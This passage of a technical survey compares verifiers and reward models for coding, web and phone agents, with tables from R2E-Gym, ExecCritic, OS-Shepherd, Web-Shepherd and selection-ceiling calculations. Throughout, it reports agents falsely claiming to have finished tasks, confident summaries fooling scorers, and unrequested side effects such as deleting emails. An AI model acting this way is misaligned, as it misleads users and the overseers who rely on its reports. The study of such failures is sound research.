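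Dockerless therefore has most of its ability before it searches anything, and much of that ability may come from the human fix. The questions, the sub-agents and the final verdict all draw on the fix, and Zeng and colleagues report no version that works without it. A new issue has no fix yet, so Dockerless can't choose among an agent's attempts to solve it. Zeng and colleagues built Dockerless to filter training runs and reward agents on old issues that have a fix but whose tests won't run, and it suits that purpose. Its lead over earlier trained verifiers is also hard to interpret, since those were designed to judge without the fix.

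In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, an agent explores the repository as it was before the fix and writes a list of criteria for the issue. It may read the existing tests, but not the hidden tests, the human fix or the project's history. A model then grades each patch against the criteria without seeing the run that produced it, so the coding agent's thoughts can't influence the grade. Correct patches tended to get higher scores than incorrect ones, but it is unclear how much exploring the repository contributes, because the list of criteria could help by itself.

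### Running tests

Even careful reading doesn't show what code does when it runs. *R2E-Gym* therefore pairs its learned scorer with a testing agent, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 2,203 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tests. For each issue, the agent explores the repository, looks at how the existing tests work and writes a script of ten new tests. A candidate patch gets one point for each new test it passes, but no points if another candidate does better on the project's existing tests.

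The learned scorer is the 14-billion-parameter verifier described earlier. It learned from 5,700 runs, half of them successes (the 3,321 runs listed for it earlier are those that trained the coding agent). The hybrid verifier keeps only the n patches with the highest learned scores, and for those it calculates:

hybrid score = new tests passed + learned score

The number of tests is a whole number and the learned score lies between 0 and 1, so the tests decide first and the learned score breaks ties. Here is an invented example with five patches and n = 4:

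| Patch | Learned score | Breaks existing tests | New tests passed | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | no | 7 | 7.91 |
| B | 0.84 | no | 9 | 9.84 |
| C | 0.70 | yes | 9 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.62 | no | 9 | 9.62 |
| E | 0.35 | no | 10 | removed |

The learned score alone would choose A, and the tests alone would choose E. The hybrid chooses B.

*R2E-Gym* tested these methods on 26 attempts per SWE-bench Verified task by its own 32-billion-parameter coding agent:

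| Method | Tasks solved | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% | 0% |
| Learned score alone | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% | 31% |
| Learned score and existing tests | 47.4% | 43% |
| Hybrid with tests from Agentless | 48.8% | 48% |
| Hybrid without the top-n filter | 49.8% | 51% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% | 55% |
| Best possible choice (oracle pass@26) | 64.4% | 100% |

More than half of the hybrid's gain over the learned score comes from the project's existing tests, which need a working environment to run. The new tests add another 3.6 points. Of those, 2.2 points, or 11 tasks out of 500, come from using the trained testing agent instead of Agentless, which writes its tests without interacting with the repository. The filter on learned scores accounts for six tasks, which could be due to chance.

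Writing more tests can also be a better use of computing time than making more attempts. With 16 attempts per task, the hybrid solved 47.6% of tasks. Adding five more attempts raised this to 48.4%, while adding five more runs of the testing agent instead raised it to 49.3%, and a testing run usually takes less computing time than an attempt.

### Why the two kinds of error combine well

Generated tests usually fail to distinguish correct patches from wrong ones. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best wrong one. Many tests passed even on the unfixed code, so they had not reproduced the bug. Many others failed even on the human fix, mainly because the tests themselves had bugs. *R2E-Gym* calls a test toxic if it passes wrong patches and fails correct ones. Toxic tests were rare, but they made up as much as 10% of the tests on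 a few tasks.

A learned scorer nearly always gives two patches different scores, but it may do so for bad reasons. In one run on a SymPy issue, the scorer accepted a wrong patch and attended most to the agent's claims that it had reproduced the issue and covered the edge cases. Attention is only a rough guide to why a model gave an answer. As a firmer test, *R2E-Gym* trained a scorer on the final patch alone, and its selections solved 37.6% of the tasks, compared with 42.8% for the scorer that saw the whole run. The paper takes this drop as a sign that the full-run scorer relies on cues such as the agent's thoughts. But a run also contains real evidence, such as command output, so some of the drop probably comes from losing that evidence.

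An agent's confident summary can mislead a scorer but can't make a test pass, and a bug in a test doesn't make the summary more convincing. The scorer's errors should therefore overlap only partly with the tests' errors. How much this helps depends on which tasks each gets wrong. Suppose an agent has produced one correct and one wrong patch for each of many tasks. The tests favour the correct patch on 30% of the tasks, favour the wrong one on 5%, and tie on 65%. The scorer picks the correct patch on 70% of the tasks.

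| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Tests, with a coin toss for ties | 30% + 0.65 × 50% = 62.5% |
| Scorer alone | 70% |
| Tests, with the scorer breaking ties, if it is right on 70% of them | 30% + 0.65 × 70% = 75.5% |
| Tests, with the scorer breaking ties, if it is right on 60% of them | 30% + 0.65 × 60% = 69% |

In the last row, the ties are the hard cases, and the combination is slightly worse than the scorer alone. Tests improve on a scorer only if they are right more often than the scorer would be on the pairs of patches they separate, as they evidently were in *R2E-Gym*. Both methods may still fail on an ambiguous issue, since the testing agent and the scorer can both misread it.

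### Later evidence on tests

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) applied the same hybrid to a stronger agent. A single attempt solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and the hybrid solved 57.9% with eight attempts and 59.0% with sixteen. A perfect choice would have solved 71.0%. Tests alone and the learned score alone each gained more than ten points, but less than the hybrid. With sixteen attempts, the hybrid closed 58% of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice, close to the 55% in *R2E-Gym*. The two results aren't independent, because two of R2E-Gym's lead developers also trained DeepSWE's verifiers.

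A better learned scorer may leave less for tests to add. Shum and colleagues compared tests and learned scores on the same sets of 32 attempts per task:

| Method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Tests from Agentless | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| Tests from DeepSWE | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| Learned score from DeepSWE | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

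When choosing among the stronger agent's attempts, using tests barely helped or did harm, while using SWE-RM's learned score gained more than seven points. Shum and colleagues didn't report results for selecting with SWE-RM and tests together, so it is unclear whether tests would still improve a scorer this good.

### Tests as feedback

An agent can also learn from tests that its patch is wrong while it can still change it. An agent's own tests are likely to share the mistakes in its patch, so *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has one agent write the tests and another write the patch.

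The test agent writes a test after seeing the issue and the unfixed code, but not the patch. Software runs the test on the unfixed code and accepts it only if it fails. A repair agent then writes a patch and can revise it up to five times after seeing the test's output, but it can't change the test. The process ends when the patch passes.

Tao and colleagues built both agents from the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained them separately. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, depending on who wrote the tests:

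| Source of the tests | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Both repair agents did worse with tests from the untrained test agent than with no tests. Only 22.2% of these tests failed on the unfixed code and passed on the human fix. A test with a wrong expectation also fails on the unfixed code, so the software accepts it, and the repair agent may then break a correct patch to make the test pass.

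Training the test agent to imitate 5,000 test-writing runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the share of valid tests to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. The agent received a positive reward only if its test failed on the unfixed code and passed on the human fix, and a larger one if the test also separated correct from incorrect patches by other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote valid tests 87.8% of the time, but its tests helped the repair agents only about one point more than the trained agent's tests did.

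Tao and colleagues also found a hint that written reasoning matters in training. When the test agent first imitated GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, which didn't include the model's reasoning, reinforcement learning brought it to only 36.2%. The DeepSeek runs did include reasoning, but the two teachers differ in other ways too, so the missing reasoning may not be the cause.

Feedback from generated tests helped more on SWE-bench Verified than on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests raised its success rate from 81.5% to 85.7% on Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on Pro, where the hidden tests would have raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller on Pro because its tasks involve more separate behaviours, while each generated set of tests covers only one. The test agent, trained only on Python, also did well on Rust (66.7% valid tests) and C++ (58.3%), but poorly on C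 (26.1%) and Java (2.4%).

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a verifier that picks out the claims in a run, works out separately what the task requires, runs checks and saves the evidence. If it has no reliable check, it reports "not verified" instead of giving a verdict. That would avoid pushing an agent to satisfy a bad test, provided that the verifier can tell which checks are reliable. A test's failure on the unfixed code evidently doesn't show that the test is reliable, since most of the untrained test agent's tests were invalid and lowered the success rate when ExecCritic used them.

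## How are reward models for web and computer-use agents built?

Reward models for web and computer-use agents are either outcome models, which judge a finished run, or step models (process reward models), which score individual actions, often before the agent carries them out. Step models matter more here than in coding, because an agent on a live website often can't attempt a task several times and keep the best result.

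### What differs from judging code

A verifier can read a coding agent's patch in full. A web agent's result is a change on somebody else's server, such as an order or a booking, and the verifier has only the screenshots or accessibility trees from the run. These may not show the result. For example, if the agent saves a spreadsheet and closes it, the last screenshot doesn't show the cells.

The goals are also looser. In one case that Sun and colleagues describe, an agent presented a documentary as recently popular although the page dated it to 2017. Nothing in the run supported the claim, but no simple rule defines "recently popular". The contents of live sites also change, so a reference answer for the best-rated chair may be wrong a week later. Live sites also block automated visitors. Sun and colleagues instruct judges to fail a run if a login wall or an anti-bot page permanently blocks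 the agent, even if the agent acted sensibly throughout. A model trained on such labels learns to predict whether the task got done rather than whether the agent was competent.

An agent can also do damage while completing the task, for example by deleting an email that the user only asked it to read. Annotators rated 439 successful OSReward runs for such side effects and found that 59 included a minor action the user hadn't asked for.

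Finally, agents often report success on tasks they did not complete. Sun and colleagues call these runs false successes. In one of their examples, an agent had to run "git status" in a terminal. It reported that the task was complete, but the command and its output never appeared on the screen.

### The first web reward models

Early systems used prompted models as judges. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) describes one from 2024, *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, in which a model decided whether a run had succeeded and, if it hadn't, gave the agent feedback for another try. Another 2024 system asked a general model to rate the states an agent could reach and used the ratings to search for the most promising route. Judging every step this way is expensive. Kim and colleagues estimate that a search with GPT-4o over WebArena's 812 tasks costs about $14,000,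 or $17 per task.

*WebRL*, also from 2024, trained its own outcome model instead. Its agent learned by reinforcement learning on a curriculum of tasks that changed during training, with rewards based on the outcome model's judgment of success or failure. A single verdict at the end gives little information about which of twenty actions caused a failure, a problem Kim and colleagues tried to address with a step model.

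### OS-Shepherd, an outcome model

OS-Shepherd judges runs on websites, desktops and phones. It receives the task instruction, the agent's thoughts and actions at every step as text, and the last five screenshots, usually with a red circle where the agent clicked. It then writes a short explanation and ends with SUCCESS or FAIL. The median run in its training data has 12 steps, so on a typical run the model gets screenshots of fewer than half of the steps and only text for the rest.

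Sun and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-9B, a general model that reads text and images, and trained it in two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the explanations and verdicts in 96,600 samples, whose labels came from the panel of prompted judges described earlier. In 45% of the samples, the model saw the last five screenshots. The others showed the last three, the first and the last two, or up to ten, so that the model would learn to handle different inputs. Sun and colleagues ran three passes through the data but kept the model from the end of the first because the later passes didn't improve it.

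The model still accepted many false successes after this stage, so the second stage concentrated on them. It had four steps:

1. Sun and colleagues had the model judge runs once with its most likely answer and then several more times with some randomness.
2. They collected about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes on which the most likely answer was wrong but some of the random ones were right. They also kept some ordinary successes, so that the model wouldn't learn to reject everything.
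3. For each of these runs, the model wrote eight new judgments, each of which earned the reward described earlier: 1.0 for a correct verdict and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format.
4. Training made the judgments that scored above the average of their group of eight more likely, and those below it less likely.

The fourth step explains the choice of runs in the second. If three of the eight verdicts are right, the average reward is (3 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.1) ÷ 8 = 0.44, and the three right verdicts score above it. If all eight are wrong, they all earn 0.1, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing. The useful runs are therefore those that the model sometimes judges correctly, and the stage does little for failures that it never recognises.

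The table shows both sizes of the model before and after training. OSReward-Hard is a subset of 284 runs, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on. Failures make up 70% of the subset.

| Model | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Hard: accuracy | Hard: successes accepted | Hard: failures caught | Hard: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 98.9% | 59.9% | 39.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% |
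| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 60.2% | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 82.2% | 92.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% | 83.7% | 36.9% | 60.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 62.7% | 68.6% | 60.1% | 64.3% |

On the full benchmark, the trained 9B model clearly improves on its base model, catching about 150 more of the 579 failures while wrongly rejecting about 54 more of the 440 successes. On the hard subset, accuracy rises by 21 points but balanced accuracy by only 6. The trained model catches 114 of the 198 failures, up from 28 for the base model, but accepts 57 of the 86 successes, down from 84. Much of the accuracy gain comes from rejecting more runs in a subset where most runs failed and rejecting every run would give 70% accuracy.

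Sun and colleagues similarly report that the first stage brought most of the gain in accuracy. The second left the model about as good overall at telling successes from failures, but made it catch more failures and reject more successes. This may be a good trade for a reward model, since accepting a failure teaches the agent to repeat it.

The 35B model performed about as well as the 9B model, despite having four times the parameters. It is half a point less accurate on the full benchmark, a difference of five runs, and 2.4 points better in balanced accuracy on the hard subset, a difference that could be chance with only 284 runs. This may be because both models learned from the same labels and so inherited the same mistakes. The size comparison is also less clear-cut because the larger model, like SWE-RM, is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

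Neither model is good at grading how well an agent completed a successful task, although 61% of the training samples include such ratings. The 9B model scored 44% when rating whether the agent had stayed within the request, below the 50% it would have scored by always giving the same rating. Its verdicts therefore offer little protection against side effects.

### What drives the verdict

Sun and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the input to twelve prompted judges to see which parts mattered. They did not run this test on OS-Shepherd.

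| Change to the input | Average loss of accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's thoughts and actions | 7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove the thoughts but keep the actions | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show three screenshots instead of five, or the first and the last two | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Remove the red click marker | none | 5–7% |

The changes to the screenshots altered no more verdicts than repeating the same judgment does (6% to 9%). When Sun and colleagues varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen, each judge's accuracy moved by two or three points without a trend. Removing the text hurt performance substantially, especially on web runs, where the loss was several times the average. In those runs, the agent's typed search terms and form entries often show what it was trying to do, while the last few screenshots may not.

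Sun and colleagues conclude that judges are lenient because they rely more on the agent's own account than on the screen. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Most of the loss came from removing the actions, which are a fairly factual record, and the judges were slightly more accurate with the thoughts than without them. The experiments also removed the thoughts from the whole run, so they can't show how much a closing claim alone affects a judge's verdict.

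Still, such a claim could plausibly mislead a model that works this way. For the steps before the last five, the model's only evidence of what happened is the agent's account. The list of actions shows what the agent tried to do, but an action can fail without any sign in the text. In the "git status" example, the text describes an agent that did its work and reported success. To reject the run, a judge has to look at the terminal and notice that something is missing, which is harder than noticing an error message. If the judge relies mainly on the text, the closing claim is consistent with the rest of that text.

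All the judges' instructions included a warning that the action history may wrongly claim success and that listed actions may not have worked. Even so, every judge's most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task, and this mistake accounted for two thirds of all errors. On the hard subset, judges also missed failures caused by misreading the screen more often than those caused by bad planning, which often shows in the agent's thoughts.

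On OSWorld's desktop tasks, the accuracy of eight judges fell from 76% to 57% on runs of more than 16 steps, and the rate at which they accepted failed runs rose from 20% to 37%. Sun and colleagues explain this by the five screenshots the judges received, which can't confirm that the agent completed a long task. But the judges didn't improve when they received sixteen, so they may also be bad at using the screenshots they have.

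Training on false successes may have taught OS-Shepherd to check the screen, or only made it more likely to judge any run a failure. The evidence points to the latter, because the second stage left the part of the model that processes images unchanged and mostly traded one kind of error for the other. Repeating the ablations on the trained model would help settle this.

### Step models

Choosing the best of several finished runs works for coding because a failed attempt does no harm, but some web actions can't be undone. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes eight attempts to book a non-refundable plane ticket, which would leave the user paying for eight tickets. The choice therefore has to be made before the agent acts, among the actions it is considering.

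Web-Shepherd, a model by Kim and colleagues, works with checklists. To build its training data, people wrote instructions for real websites and demonstrated how to carry them out. GPT-4o turned each demonstration into a checklist of typically three to five subgoals. These were deliberately coarse so that the list would also fit other routes to the same goal. Setting two filters, for example, became a single item called "filtering". At each step, the human's action served as the right answer, and up to five different actions proposed by various models served as wrong ones. Some of the models' actions were also reasonable, since clicking a search box and typing straight into it lead to the same place. Kim and colleagues used rules to remove such cases, but the rules probably missed some. This produced about 40,000 pairs of a right and a wrong action.

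For a new task, Web-Shepherd first writes its own checklist. Then, for each proposed action, it writes feedback and judges whether each item is done, with the answer "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". The score is the average over the items:

score = average of [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Suppose the chair-buying agent has reached the checkout, which asks for a phone number. The checklist has four items: search for ergonomic chairs, sort them by rating, add the top one to the cart, and place the order. The agent is considering two actions, and the probabilities here are invented:

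| Proposed action | Items 1 to 3, P(Yes) | Item 4, P(Yes) | Item 4, P(In Progress) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report that the chair is ordered | 0.95 each | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Type in the phone number | 0.95 each | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Kim and colleagues tested Web-Shepherd on 165 WebArena tasks. GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions at each step, and the agent carried out the one that Web-Shepherd scored highest. The agent solved 57 tasks with the 8-billion-parameter version of Web-Shepherd, compared with 39 without it. When the agent instead used Web-Shepherd's feedback to revise any action that scored lower than the previous step, it solved 46.

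Kim and colleagues list three common mistakes that Web-Shepherd makes. It sometimes gave a low score to scrolling when the next screen would have shown the answer. It sometimes ignored the effect of earlier actions, which led the agent to repeat them. It also wrote checklists that assumed features the site didn't have, such as a filter. Screenshots helped little here too. On three groups of tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of demonstrations on real websites, the 3-billion-parameter version more often ranked the human's action first at every step of a run when it was given only the accessibility tree than when it was also given a screenshot. On the WebArena tasks, it did slightly better with both.

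Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WebArbiter*, argue that checklists break too easily when a page changes. Their model instead compares two proposed actions. It reads the page's accessibility tree and the agent's reasoning for each action, then works out a few principles for the situation, such as whether the reasoning is correct and whether the action makes progress. It applies these principles to both actions and picks the better one. They trained it on Web-Shepherd's data, again in two stages. OpenAI's o3 first wrote comparisons for the model to imitate, and reinforcement learning then gave it +1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. The project's model page, *WebArbiter* (2026), lists 9,642 examples for the first stage and 18,921 pairs for the second.

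An agent guided by WebArbiter solved up to 6.4 percentage points more of the same kind of WebArena tasks than one guided by Web-Shepherd, or about 11 of 165 tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without the o3 examples gave unstable results across websites. Because WebArbiter reads the agent's reasoning for each action, a persuasive argument for a bad action might mislead it, much as an agent's closing claim misleads an outcome model.

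In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) used human labels because they found GPT-4o much less reliable than people at telling right steps from wrong ones. People marked 52,000 steps on Android phones as right or wrong, half from runs in AndroidWorld and half from a collection of recorded phone sessions with more varied apps. GPT-4o wrote only the explanations. An action's score is how strongly the reward model favors the answer "positive".

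When GUI-Shepherd chose among proposed actions in AndroidWorld, the agent's success rate rose from 32.8% to 37.9%, or six more tasks out of 116. Training the agent with GUI-Shepherd's scores as rewards raised the rate to 40.5%, compared with 37.0% for training with an outcome reward, a difference of only four tasks. GUI-Shepherd's training data included steps from AndroidWorld, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar apps.

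All these models judge a screen in a single look. The step judge in *GUI-PRA* (2025) instead writes criteria for the current state, then uses visual tools to find and examine the relevant parts of the screen. On two phone benchmarks, this gave average gains of 5.0 and 6.5 points over ordinary step models. Since judges rely so heavily on text, reading the screen better could plausibly improve them.

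### From step scores to a verdict on the run

A step model can choose the next action without judging the whole run, but filtering runs or rewarding an agent for its result requires combining the step scores. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) score each token of an action by comparing the probabilities that a language model gave it before and after reinforcement learning, so they don't need to train a separate reward model. They list several ways to combine the scores: the sum, the average, a weighted average that counts some positions more than others, and the highest or lowest value. They found that the best method varied from task to task.

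The table applies four of these methods to three invented attempts at ordering the chair.

| Run | Outcome | Step scores | Sum | Average | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stops at the checkout and reports success | failure | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B: opens a wrong menu, goes back, places the order | success | 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.79 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
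| C: scrolls until it runs out of steps | failure | 0.6 twelve times | 7.2 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Summing the scores ranks C first because it is the longest run. Taking the lowest score also ranks C first, because B's lowest score comes from a mistake that the agent corrected. The average and the last score both rank B first, but the average puts it only just ahead of A, which failed at the one step that counted.

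These methods depend on the step model detecting that the closing claim in A is false. If it treats the claim as true and gives the last step 0.95 instead of 0.1, the average for A rises to 0.91, and A ranks first by average, lowest score and last score. The sum still picks C, so no method picks the run that succeeded.

Web-Shepherd's scores have a related problem when used to judge whole runs. An agent that has done three of the four items on its checklist and then falsely reports success still gets 0.76, although the user has no chair. The score measures progress, which is fine for comparing two actions at the same point, but a run succeeds only if every item is done. The trend in scores over a run may be more informative. Kim and colleagues plotted the scores of 30 successful and 30 failed runs and found that scores rose steadily in the successful runs and stayed fairly flat in the failed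 ones, but they didn't test this as a way of judging runs. WebArbiter's comparisons are even harder to turn into verdicts, since the better of two actions may still be bad.

Some systems judge different aspects of a run separately. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate prompted judges for the outcome, the agent's plan and the execution of each step, because successful runs can contain wrong actions and failed runs can contain right ones. The three judges agreed with people on 90%, 88.7% and 90.6% of cases, respectively. Bu and colleagues also found that many mistakes can only be recognised several steps later, which limits any model that scores an action as soon as the agent proposes it.

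*OS-Themis* (2026) connects the two levels by having several agents check whether the run reached its milestones, then reviewing their evidence to reach a verdict on the whole run. Phone agents trained with these verdicts gained up to 7.1% on AndroidWorld over agents trained with other rewards, and using the verdicts to filter training runs improved Qwen3-VL models by 6.9%. This procedure takes more computation per run than a single reading by a 9-billion-parameter model, but it makes the judge look for evidence of each milestone before it considers the agent's claim to have finished.

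## How much of the gap between one attempt and the best attempt does selection recover?

On SWE-bench Verified, verifiers trained on labelled runs have closed a little over half of the gap between a single attempt and always choosing the best attempt, sometimes with help from tests. The agents in those experiments solved 20% to 42% of the tasks in one attempt. For two stronger agents, which solve about three quarters of the tasks, a prompted judge closed only 6% of the gap for one and 21% for the other.

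### The ceiling on selection

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.8⁸, or 17%, so oracle pass@8 is 83%. Suppose also that a verifier accepts 90% of the correct attempts and 20% of the wrong ones, and the agent submits one of the accepted attempts at random.

Out of 100 attempts, 20 are correct and the verifier accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 16 of the 80 wrong ones. An accepted attempt is therefore correct with probability 18 ÷ 34, or 53%, and this doesn't depend on how many attempts there were. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one. If p is the chance of success per attempt, t the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts, then:

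ceiling = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

With eight attempts, the verifier accepts at least one 96% of the time, and the agent submits a correct patch 51% of the time. The table assumes that the agent picks one at random if the verifier rejects every attempt.

| Attempts | Oracle | Selected | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | – |
| 2 | 36% | 31% | 70% |
| 4 | 59% | 43% | 60% |
| 8 | 83% | 51% | 49% |
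| 16 | 97% | 53% | 43% |

The verifier is equally good in every row. The share of the gap that selection closes falls as the number of attempts grows, because the oracle rate keeps rising after the selected rate has levelled off. A study with few attempts per task can therefore report a better figure than a study with many, even if its verifier is no better.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

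odds at the ceiling = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (t ÷ f)

The ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio t ÷ f, which is 4.5 here. If the verifier accepted every correct attempt, the ceiling would rise from 53% to 56%. If it instead accepted only 10% of the wrong ones, the ceiling would rise to 69%, so reducing wrong acceptances matters more. The ceiling also depends heavily on how often the agent solves the task. With the same verifier, the ceiling is 95% for a task the agent solves 80% of the time. For a task the agent solves 5% of the time, the ceiling is only 19%, although sixteen attempts would include at least one correct patch 56% of the time.

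### Why extra attempts can make the choice worse

Submitting the attempt with the highest score usually works better than picking at random among the accepted ones. But a single overrated failure can be chosen over a correct attempt, and every extra attempt adds another chance of this happening.

On the task with a 20% chance of success per attempt, a verifier that overrates 2% of wrong attempts does best with twelve attempts, choosing correctly 77% of the time. With 32 attempts, this falls to 60%. Each attempt has a 1.6% chance of being an overrated failure (2% of 80%). Twelve attempts have a 93% chance of including a correct patch, so a thirteenth adds little but carries the same 1.6% risk as the first.

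Developers have seen this decline in practice. *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified* (Gao and Tian, 2025) describes a ByteDance coding agent. Gao and Tian first discarded patches that failed the project's existing tests and had OpenAI's o1 choose among the rest. The success rate peaked at five or six patches per task. It was lower with eight or nine patches than with three or four, although the oracle rate kept rising.

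Nebius found in 2024 that its trained critic didn't always choose better runs when it had more to choose from. Like Shum and colleagues, Nebius attributed this to occasional unfamiliar runs that the critic scored too high. When the critic also guided the agent's steps through lookahead, the success rate rose steadily with the number of runs, which suggests that guided agents produce fewer unfamiliar runs.

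Gao and Tian's system uses agreement between attempts, information that isn't available to a verifier that scores each run separately. It groups patches that are identical apart from comments, and an agent with access to the repository first checks the patch from the largest group. If the agent is unsure, several such agents vote on the distinct patches. The full system solved 70.6% of the tasks, while the best of the three models that wrote the patches solved 60.6% to 62.6% in one attempt. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the voting, because the system also filters patches with tests.

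### Ranking across tasks and within them

Because most papers pool the runs from all tasks, a verifier can get a good AUC largely by recognising easy tasks. Suppose an agent solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and a verifier gives every run on an easy task a score of 0.9 and every run on a hard task 0.1. For a random success and a random failure, there is an 81% chance that the success comes from an easy task and the failure from a hard one, an 18% chance that the scores are tied, and a 1% chance that the order is wrong. The AUC is 0.81 + 0.18 ÷ 2 = 0.90, which is higher than that of any verifier Shum and colleagues tested, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. But all attempts at the same task have the same score, so selection is a random pick and closes none of the gap.

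A verifier could also rank the attempts at each task perfectly but score some tasks higher than others for reasons unrelated to success. Its selections would be perfect, but its pooled AUC could be close to 0.5.

Pooled AUC is a poor measure of selection because almost none of the pairs it counts come from the same task. Shum and colleagues collected 32 runs by Qwen3-Coder-Flash on each of 500 tasks, and 51.6% of the runs succeeded. Pairing every success with every failure gives about 64 million pairs. A single task has at most 16 × 16 = 256 such pairs, so at most 128,000 pairs, or 0.2%, compare two attempts at the same task.

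Their results show that a verifier's AUC and the success rate of the runs it selects can diverge widely. On runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, the SWE-Gym verifier had an AUC of 0.752 and SWE-RM had 0.768, but the runs they selected solved 65.4% and 74.6% of the tasks. The SWE-Gym verifier's short input limit explains some of this difference. The two verifiers that behaved so differently as training rewards improved the success rate by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, although their AUCs differed by 0.095.

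A more useful measure would be the AUC within each task that has both successes and failures, averaged over tasks. One could also train a verifier on pairs of runs from the same task, so that recognising easy tasks doesn't help it. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier trained this way on runs by DeepSWE. In a pipeline that also ran tests, its selections from sixteen attempts solved 58.8% of the tasks, compared with 59.3% for DeepSWE's usual verifier. Training on matched pairs didn't help in this one comparison, though the tests may have hidden a difference between the verifiers.

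### Measured gains

The cleanest comparisons of selection methods have every method choose from the same runs, so that no method looks better just because the agent happened to do well. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 nano produces eight patches per task, and each method chooses among those eight. The hidden tests serve only to score the final choice and to calculate the oracle rate.

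The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified. The last two rows come from *SWE-Verifier* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), which used the agent's own model as a prompted judge to choose among three runs. The final column gives the number of extra runs per extra task solved, without accounting for running the verifier.

| Verifier and agent | Attempts | Single attempt | Selected | Oracle | Gap closed | Extra runs per extra task solved |
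|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, its own 32B agent | 8 | 20.6% | 29.8% | 37.8% | 53% | 76 |
| SWE-Gym, its own 32B agent | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% | 132 |
| Nebius critic, its own 72B agent (50 tasks) | 10 | 22.8% | 37.6% | not stated | – | 61 |
| Nebius critic, GPT-4o (50 tasks) | 5 | 22.0% | 34.0% | not stated | – | 33 |
| DeepSWE verifier and tests, DeepSWE | 16 | 42.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% | 58% | 89 |
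| OpenHands critic, OpenHands | 5 | 60.6% | 66.4% | not stated | – | 69 |
| SWE-RM, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 62.0% | not stated | – | 298 |
| SWE-RM, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% | not stated | – | 408 |
| Prompted judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% | 21% | 118 |
| Prompted judge, MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% | 6% | 526 |

The SWE-Gym results (Pan et al., December 2024) are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a larger verifier can benefit from more attempts. With the Moatless Tools scaffold, results from selecting with a 7-billion-parameter verifier stopped improving after four attempts, whether the agent had 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, while results with a 32-billion-parameter verifier were still improving at eight.

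The Nebius results come from 50 tasks, so one task changes a success rate by two percentage points. Each run may also include up to ten restarts, because Zainullina and colleagues rerun the agent until it submits a patch. Without restarts, a single attempt by their own agent solved 16.2% of tasks, and choosing among ten attempts raised this to 31.3%. Nebius reported in 2024 that the share of tasks solved by at least one of five GPT-4o runs was nearly twice the average success rate, or just under 44%. By that estimate, the critic closed slightly more than half of the gap between the average run and the best of five. On all 500 tasks, Nebius's own agent solved 40.8% with lookahead and fifteen runs.

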